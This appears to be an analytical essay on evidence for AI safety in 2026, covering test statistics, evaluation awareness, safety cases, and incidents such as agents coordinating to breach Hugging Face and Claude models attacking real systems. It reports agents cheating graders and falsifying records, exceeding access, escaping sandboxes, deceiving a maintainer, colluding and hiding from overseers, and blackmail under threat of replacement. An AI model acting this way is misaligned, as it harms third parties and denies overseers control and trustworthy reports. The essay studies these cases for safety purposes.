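Driverless cars are probably the best example of an AI system used enough to support a strong claim about safety. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 injury crashes. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury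 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The result could still be wrong if Waymo misjudged how often comparable drivers crash. An independent study of about 50 million miles is reassuring. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

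The evidence about deaths is much weaker. American traffic kills slightly more than one person per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would involve only about three deaths. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would barely show that the cars had a lower death rate than average.

An average can also hide danger in unusual conditions. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Separately, in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. But it had already paused these rides after similar incidents in May, and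 its cars kept entering construction zones after it tried to fix the problem.

Suppose a car drives one mile in a thousand near a closure and is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Compared with a car that is equally safe everywhere, its average crash rate is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 1.1,

or only 10% higher. An 82% advantage over human drivers would shrink to about 80%, and someone who saw only the average would have no idea that closures were so dangerous.

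Even so, Waymo has better evidence than anyone has for a general-purpose language model. Driving is a bounded task, and a regulator can prohibit one part of it, as California did, while the cars keep working in town. People ask a language model for anything from a recipe to a tax return, so an average failure rate across all these uses is a poor guide to any one of them. Crashes are also fairly easy to count and to compare with human driving, mile for mile. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine, there may be no record of the harm, and nobody knows how often people would have got the dose wrong without the chatbot.

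Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles are constantly changing, so many of the miles in its long record may have been driven by older versions. But a car has much the same job after an update, while a new language model often comes with new tools, and people soon give it work that nobody gave the previous one.

### Tests that differ from real use

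The rule of three applies only if testers choose tasks at random from the work the model will do. Suppose an invoice agent has passed three million tests, but the tests left out a type of foreign invoice that makes up 1% of the company's bills. If the agent fails on one in 1,000 of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the bound the tests seemed to establish.

Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. Three million trials might consist of 3,000 invoices, each processed 1,000 times. This would reveal a lot about how the model handles those invoices, but as evidence about how it handles new ones, the test would be closer to 3,000 trials than three million.

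Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count of trials, because the earlier ones were of a different model. Rerunning automatic tests costs far less than driving another 270 million miles. But if a developer keeps adjusting its model until it passes the same tests, passing them gradually stops being good evidence of how the model will behave outside them.

Some users also search for failures deliberately. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 1,000 tries, someone who makes it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who learns from each attempt may need far fewer. Measuring how much effort a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards is therefore more informative about misuse than counting harmless conversations with ordinary users.

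### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is a newer problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic has measured whether this awareness affects what the model does. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge model scored what they found. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which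 direction. The objection is fair because the percentage alone doesn't show whether the tests make the model look better or worse than it is.

Reading what a model writes isn't enough to tell how often it recognises a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that a Mythos model behaved as if it knew about a test, though its chain of thought showed no sign of this. Models can also differ in how readily they suggest they are being tested and in how well they can judge whether they are. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, using four models that acted as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

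Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness), because a model with dangerous aims could behave well only during tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that a model without them passes a safety test 95% of the time.

| | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that the model is dangerous, after it passes |
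|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model can't recognise the test | 10% | about 1% |
| A dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well | 95% | 10% |

A dangerous model that can recognise a test may pass it by hiding how it would otherwise behave, so a pass does not show that the risk is low. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, warns about this combination of awareness and deceit, and expects it to become harder to detect as models become more capable.

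The table also shows why a model's awareness that it is being tested is not evidence of deceit. A well-behaved model could recognise the test just as easily as a deceptive one. Many test scenarios are contrived, and a capable model would probably notice this whatever its aims.

The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better in tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The gap between tests and real use was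 largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose.

These results suggest that some safety tests make models look worse than they are. The results are weaker evidence about a model that hides dangerous aims. If a model already suspects a test, confirming the suspicion may not change its behavior much, and an average over ordinary decisions could easily miss rare, calculated misconduct.

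In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* set out the company's main methods and their shortcomings. OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitors models during training and deployment, and has auditors try to expose bad behaviour. Combining these methods is sensible because real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But observing real work may reveal a failure only after it has happened, which is too late if the first failure could be a disaster.

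A bad test result is still useful even if the model thought it was in a simulation. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the incident to find out why. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, regardless of the model's reasoning about simulations. That seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them.

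### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers can learn more from each request by estimating the chance that it produces an unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request, or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. A request that got a safe answer on the first try may have a one-in-1,000 chance of getting a harmful one.

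They convert each probability, *p*, into a score,

−ln(−ln *p*),

and look only at the ten highest scores. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, near the top, the score should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit that line and extend it to far more requests than they tested. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln *p*, for the riskiest request, by about the same factor. If the factor is one half, the forecast could look like this:

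| Number of requests | −ln *p* for the riskiest request | Its chance of producing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7 | 18% |

A tester who took one answer to each of 1,000 requests would probably see no serious failures. But a set of 100,000 requests would include one that produced a serious failure nearly a fifth of the time.

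Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the models and sample sizes in their main experiment, that figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Overestimates are usually the safer mistake, although they could lead a developer to delay a useful model unnecessarily.

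They also tested for unintended aims, using multiple-choice questions that let a model choose to gain power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

For common types of misuse, this is an improvement on counting failures, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin. If the forecast is one in 10,000, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the tests, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would mean extending the line a million-fold.

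The method also assumes that the riskiest requests in real use follow the same pattern as those in the test. If an agent paid an invoice twice only when it was dated 29 February, and the test included no such invoice, the other scores would not reveal the problem. They would also not reveal that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to real requests as they arrive, which would help with both problems because developers could update the forecast before the worst cases appeared.

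### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case combines test results with other grounds for confidence. For the invoice agent, a short one might look like this:

- Claim: a fault in the agent cannot cost the company more than £10,000.
- Argument: the bank lets the agent send at most 20 payments a day, of up to £500 each. It blocks further payments until a clerk has checked the previous day's.
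- Evidence: the bank's settings, which the agent can't change; failed attempts by testers to exceed the limits; and a trial in which the clerk spotted all 60 wrong payments that the testers had planted.

Setting the argument out like this makes its weak points easier to find. By the rule of three, the clerk could still miss up to 5% of wrong payments, so "cannot" is too strong. If someone had mentioned the trial, the clerk may also have been unusually careful, which is a human version of evaluation awareness.

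The argument's great strength is that most of it doesn't depend on the agent, so nobody has to show that the agent fails less than once in a million payments. But the case covers only the harms its writers considered. Payment limits wouldn't stop an agent from emailing customers' bank details to a stranger, for example. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay about the engineer Nancy Leveson's book of the same name, calls safety "a system property" and points out that AI can interfere with the systems meant to control it. A good safety case therefore also has to cover the possibility that the agent could alter the records the clerk checks.

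It is much harder to make such a case for a frontier model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an ambitious attempt. One of its claims is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that is present in all situations. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment.

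If each of these four grounds had an independent 30% chance of being mistaken, the chance that all four were mistaken would be less than 1% (0.3⁴). But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that behaved well only during tests could mislead the people assessing its alignment, and an earlier model could have misled them in the same way. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

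METR reviewed this part of the argument in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could better check its reasoning than the underlying evidence. The analysis of training is the evidence least weakened when a model recognises that it is being tested, but it supports the argument only if researchers understand how training shapes a model's aims.

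## Whether training gives models the intended aims

Researchers only partly understand how training shapes a model's aims. If developers could reliably train the right aims into a model, they would need outside safeguards much less, except against misuse. The best evidence of how agents behave when most of those safeguards are missing comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

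### The break-in at Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string of characters. On 7 July the company began launching tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

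Many of the tasks were impossible, since the benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be hacked through the flaw in question. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that the agents discussed with one another.

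The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but on 8 July one of them, stuck on an impossible task, asked for ideas in an internal system that the others could also reach. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting messages there, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some acted as coordinators and handed out work. Others passed on their notes when their runs were about to end.

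Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task without hacking the program. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and concluded that a grader would check how they got the string and fail anyone who had cheated. They spent days looking for a way to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include it, so they could have received full marks by submitting the strings they could already produce.

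The agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped its private data would show how the grader worked. After one agent found a way in on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing, and about 700 joined the attack. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader. It judged that this was the main motive for about 60, and that about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

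The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Early on 12 July, most of the coordinators stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems and had gained full control of one group of computers by 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to investigate.

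METR's account has important limits. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied computing credit worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, agreed seven questions with them, and removed some details of how it had trained the research model. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

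The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have misled the investigators without their noticing. The numbers of agents and messages are probably close to right. The account of motives is less reliable because it depends on a model's summary of what the agents wrote in their chains of thought.

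### Negligent security or misaligned aims

Plenty of evidence supports blaming OpenAI's security. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and they let testing resume. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for its public products or the monitors it used on many of its training runs. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, although it has improved its monitoring since then with the benefit of hindsight.

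After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how likely a model is to compromise computer systems during these tasks. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can make this over 100 times less likely. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that known methods of control would have prevented the incident.

Evidence of misaligned aims appeared earlier, during training. An agent left the first known message for other agents in May, during a training run. OpenAI reviewed a run that contributed to the research model and found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. For example, one agent was asked to recreate a piece of software, but it obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high score.

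The agents also often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that tried. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack counts especially against the hope that training is enough, because OpenAI had already judged that model fit for public release.

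Some agents still observed ethical limits. A few called the attack unethical and refused to join. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but consulted the others and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Yet agents in the same group went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents' scruples apparently changed particular decisions but had little effect on the overall result.

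Both explanations seem right, because poor security explains how the agents got out and misaligned aims explain why they tried. The hundredfold reduction supports both, since it suggests that OpenAI had left out something that worked and that a model's good behaviour can depend heavily on its instructions and surroundings. If the number of attackers fell in proportion, seven of the 700 would remain, and it took only one agent to start the exchange of messages.

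### When a model says it is in a simulation

Anthropic changed its explanation of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission during hacking tests. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left one open. In July the company called three of these cases closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that everything it could reach was simulated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* agrees, saying that the test gave Claude false information and "the model believed it".

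By September Anthropic thought this was too generous. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real, then restarted the model from points partway through the incident. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behaviour did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

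The researchers also showed the same evidence to copies of Mythos 5 that had not been working on the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model therefore seems to have called the systems simulated partly because it had a task to finish. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and could not find a single cause for it in training.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That looks more like a careless mistake than a wrong aim, and clearer instructions could largely prevent it. The record of what happened often fits both explanations, so restarting a model with one fact changed is a good way to tell which is right.

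### Other incidents in 2026

In AISI's case, the internet connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst of these, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Without being told to deceive anyone, it invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

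Faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible in some runs, which probably encouraged the agents to look for other routes. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters for both models, so loose test conditions can't easily explain the difference.

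Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For instance, Claude submitted sensitive forms it should have left alone and worked around restrictions on data that required payment or permission. The company says these cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than its earlier incidents. It describes most of them as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

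In the best known of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had the model make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The site's filter treated the tip as spam, and the police heard about it only when Anthropic told them in October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

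The false tip seems mostly the testers' fault. If a company has a model perform invented tasks on live web pages, the model will eventually send somebody false information. The workarounds are more worrying because they resemble the July attacks on a small scale. An invoice agent with the same habit might split a payment in two if it exceeded the agent's limit.

### Which lessons carry over

Developers train models against such behaviour, and sometimes this works well. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post, most often when it faced replacement or conflicting goals. Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's claim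 that newer models no longer resort to blackmail.

How a developer trains a model affects how widely its behaviour improves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) compared several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, a very different situation from giving advice. It also helped to train models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well.

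Training the model directly on cases like those in the test raised its score on that test, but did not improve its results in separate audits. Something similar could happen to the invoice agent if its developer trains it on thousands of bills and every disputed one is stamped "disputed". The agent may learn to hold only stamped bills, and then pay one that a manager has questioned by email. An agent that had learned why companies withhold payment would hold that bill too, but the two agents would get identical scores in training.

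These results suggest that developers should teach models reasons as well as correct responses, but the results come from older models and a limited set of tests. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, however, Jack Lindsey says in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training as a whole "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The blackmail tests may be an example, because since making progress on them Anthropic has published new case studies in which agents altered records, hid a change to some code or coached a person acting for them.

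Learning to misbehave in one task can also lead a model to misbehave in others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 on a model that learned to cheat in real programming exercises. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this. A developer that overlooks some cheating in programming tasks may therefore get worse behaviour in areas it has not thought to check.

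### Models that aim for the score

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. Reward-seeking is a broader tendency to work out what the grader will reward and do that, whatever the task. A reward-seeking model can be hard to spot because graders mostly reward good work. For example, it would pay invoices correctly as long as it expected someone to grade the results.

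In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

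This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards pleasing its grader. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because this run left out safety training, which might counteract the effect. The researchers also planted the beliefs, and a model might act differently on beliefs it formed by itself.

Van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, offer a mathematical framework for why traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that if a developer makes training more varied without using more computation, it will favour strategies that work in many settings, and seeking reward is one of them. A simplified example gives the idea. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 successful practice attempts, spread evenly over different kinds of task:

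| Kinds of task | Attempts that strengthen each specialised habit | Attempts that strengthen a strategy useful everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

When a model is trained on 100 kinds of task, it gets little practice at a trick that works on only one of them, but every task gives it practice at working out what the grader wants.

Varied training could favour honestly doing what the developer intends just as much as seeking reward, because both are useful in every task. The two strategies earn different rewards when the scoring is wrong. If graders reward the wrong behaviour in 2% of 10,000 attempts, the honest strategy is rewarded 9,800 times and reward-seeking 10,000 times. The gap is small, but it always favours reward-seeking. Developers often add variety to stop models from learning narrow tricks, but that variety may also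 favour reward-seeking. This prediction still needs testing on large models, but if it is right, accurate scoring matters more as training becomes more varied.

Reward-seeking explains much, but not all, of what happened in July, when agents that already had the answers attacked another company to learn about their grader. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Many of these volunteers thought they were unlikely to pass anyway, so they may have given up little, but many agents also wrote about wanting to help their "peers". OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training that taught agents to work in teams. If so, the agents applied that training well beyond what the company intended.

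### How much newer models have improved

Newer models behave better on the tests that developers have built since the incidents. In Anthropic's simulation of Mythos 5's worst case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning also reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training, which suggests that the model learned something beyond the exercises.

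The largest improvement is in another test, which places a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026).

Mythos 5.2 more often voices suspicion that it is being tested than other recent Claude models do, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The simulated version of Mythos 5's case has a related weakness, because the newer models did harm there only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's earlier audits also gave no warning about Mythos 5 before the incidents, so a good result in the improved audits deserves some caution.

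OpenAI is changing its training to address the July behaviour directly. It now uses more graders that look at how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It is also training agents to distrust instructions from other agents without the authority to give them. These changes are sensible, since the agents in July had little reason to give up on an impossible task. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

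### What optimists and pessimists infer

Optimists can point out that the causes were fairly ordinary. The agents faced broken tasks, and training had rewarded some of their cheating and given them little practice at stopping. Developers can correct all of this, and the newer results suggest that they have begun to. The agents' aims were also narrow. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task or trying to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive their grader, and some falsified parts of their own records. But METR found little reasoning about hiding from people, and agents plotting against humanity would probably not have left 70,000 messages behind.

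Pessimists reply that narrow aims were enough to cause attacks on two companies. They also point out that developers fixed each failure after someone had seen it, then measured the fix with tests that newer models are more likely to suspect are tests. A model that had learned to please its grader would do better on those tests even if its aims had not changed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the break-in "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last. More capable agents might do as much harm and leave less evidence.

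Failures have become rarer on several measures, so the optimists have the better case about current models. The pessimists are more convincing about future models, because nobody has shown that what models learn in training now will keep guiding their behavior when they are much more capable and have more to gain by ignoring it. Alignment training cannot yet replace outside safeguards in either case. If 10,000 agents each faced a situation like those in the sandbox test, a 3.1% violation rate would mean 310 violations.

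Training can, however, greatly reduce the number of violations that get past safeguards. If a safeguard missed one violation in 100, about 39 violations would get through at Mythos 5's rate and about three at Mythos 5.2's. This assumes that the remaining violations are no harder to catch than those training removed. The calculation would be badly wrong if training had mainly taught the model to break rules only where it predicted that nothing would stop it.

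## What access limits and monitoring can do

Access restriction and monitoring are the two safeguards that apply while people are using a model. Restriction mainly guards against people who would misuse a capable model. Monitoring can also catch the model's own mistakes and actions nobody asked for. Frontier safety frameworks call for both, but the protection they give depends on what happens in use.

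### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but the company was worried about its hacking ability. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other models to have similar abilities before long, so it wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) supported this plan in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

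The company offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the first members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, which were to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products. Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had access at the start.

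*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives good reason for caution. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But no one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result shows a danger to small, poorly defended companies once an attacker has got in, but it is much weaker evidence of a danger to a well-defended bank.

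In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, since an attacker has to do both. On a scale combining about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

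The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may just have searched harder. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently already found most of curl's flaws.

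This supports restricting the model, though for a narrower reason than the one given in headlines. A jump in the ability to exploit flaws helps attackers more than defenders, who mainly need to find and fix flaws and already had help from older models in finding them. Defenders still benefit, because a model that can exploit a flaw can also confirm that the flaw is real, which saves them a lot of time.

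### What defenders did with the head start

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Five months later, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, could count only 217 that had been fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). That is about 2% of the June total. The real share is probably higher, because the two counts may not cover the same flaws and a company can repair its own code without announcing it. But Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that the programme had not yet reduced the risk enough.

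A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they fix flaws before it ends. Suppose they find 1,000 flaws a month and fix 100. After six months they will have fixed 600 and have 5,400 left, many of which an attacker with an equally good model could find. Doubling the number of people who write and install fixes would help more than restricting the model for another six months.

Anthropic now offers open-source projects free security scans and proposed repairs, and sends engineers to help the operators of power grids and water systems. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company also reorganised its restricted access into three tiers so that more defenders could qualify.

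### One model with two levels of access

On 9 June, two months after the restricted release, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. It is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, software passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the software also redirects some requests that could help a rival train its own model on Fable's answers.

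The arrangement is less drastic than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer. It also doesn't depend entirely on the weaker model recognising a bad request, since Opus 4.8 can't complete the most dangerous ones. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune that the company released the model when it did because it had more confidence in these guardrails (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

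Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filters sometimes catch harmless requests and reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. This average obscures differences between users. Someone who uses Fable 5 for recipes may never notice the filters, while a professional network defender may encounter them every day.

Amazon researchers found a way round some of the filters, which apparently led the US government to impose export controls on both models around 12 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) summarises Anthropic's account, which says that what the researchers obtained did not draw on the model's advanced hacking skills and that other public models such as GPT-5.5 could have produced it. If so, the government reacted to a failed filter without asking how much extra harm the failure allowed.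 The failure itself also matters, because a filter that fails on easy requests might also fail on hard ones.

The order covered only foreign access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. A company can restrict access by type of user only as precisely as it can identify its users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

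A developer's own tests are also a limited guide to how its filters respond to the public. Covert testing, in which the tester poses as an ordinary user, is a useful check. The US Government Accountability Office has tested four chatbots this way.

### Rivals without filters and defenders without help

Restricting access to a model works only until someone releases an equally capable one without restrictions. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. Once an open-weight model is public, its developer can't withdraw it, filter requests to it or see what people do with it.

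Holding back a typical frontier model therefore gives roughly four to seven months before open-weight models match it, and might give longer if the model is unusually far ahead. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight models had stayed their usual distance behind the trend, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. A rival could shorten this time by learning from the new model's success.

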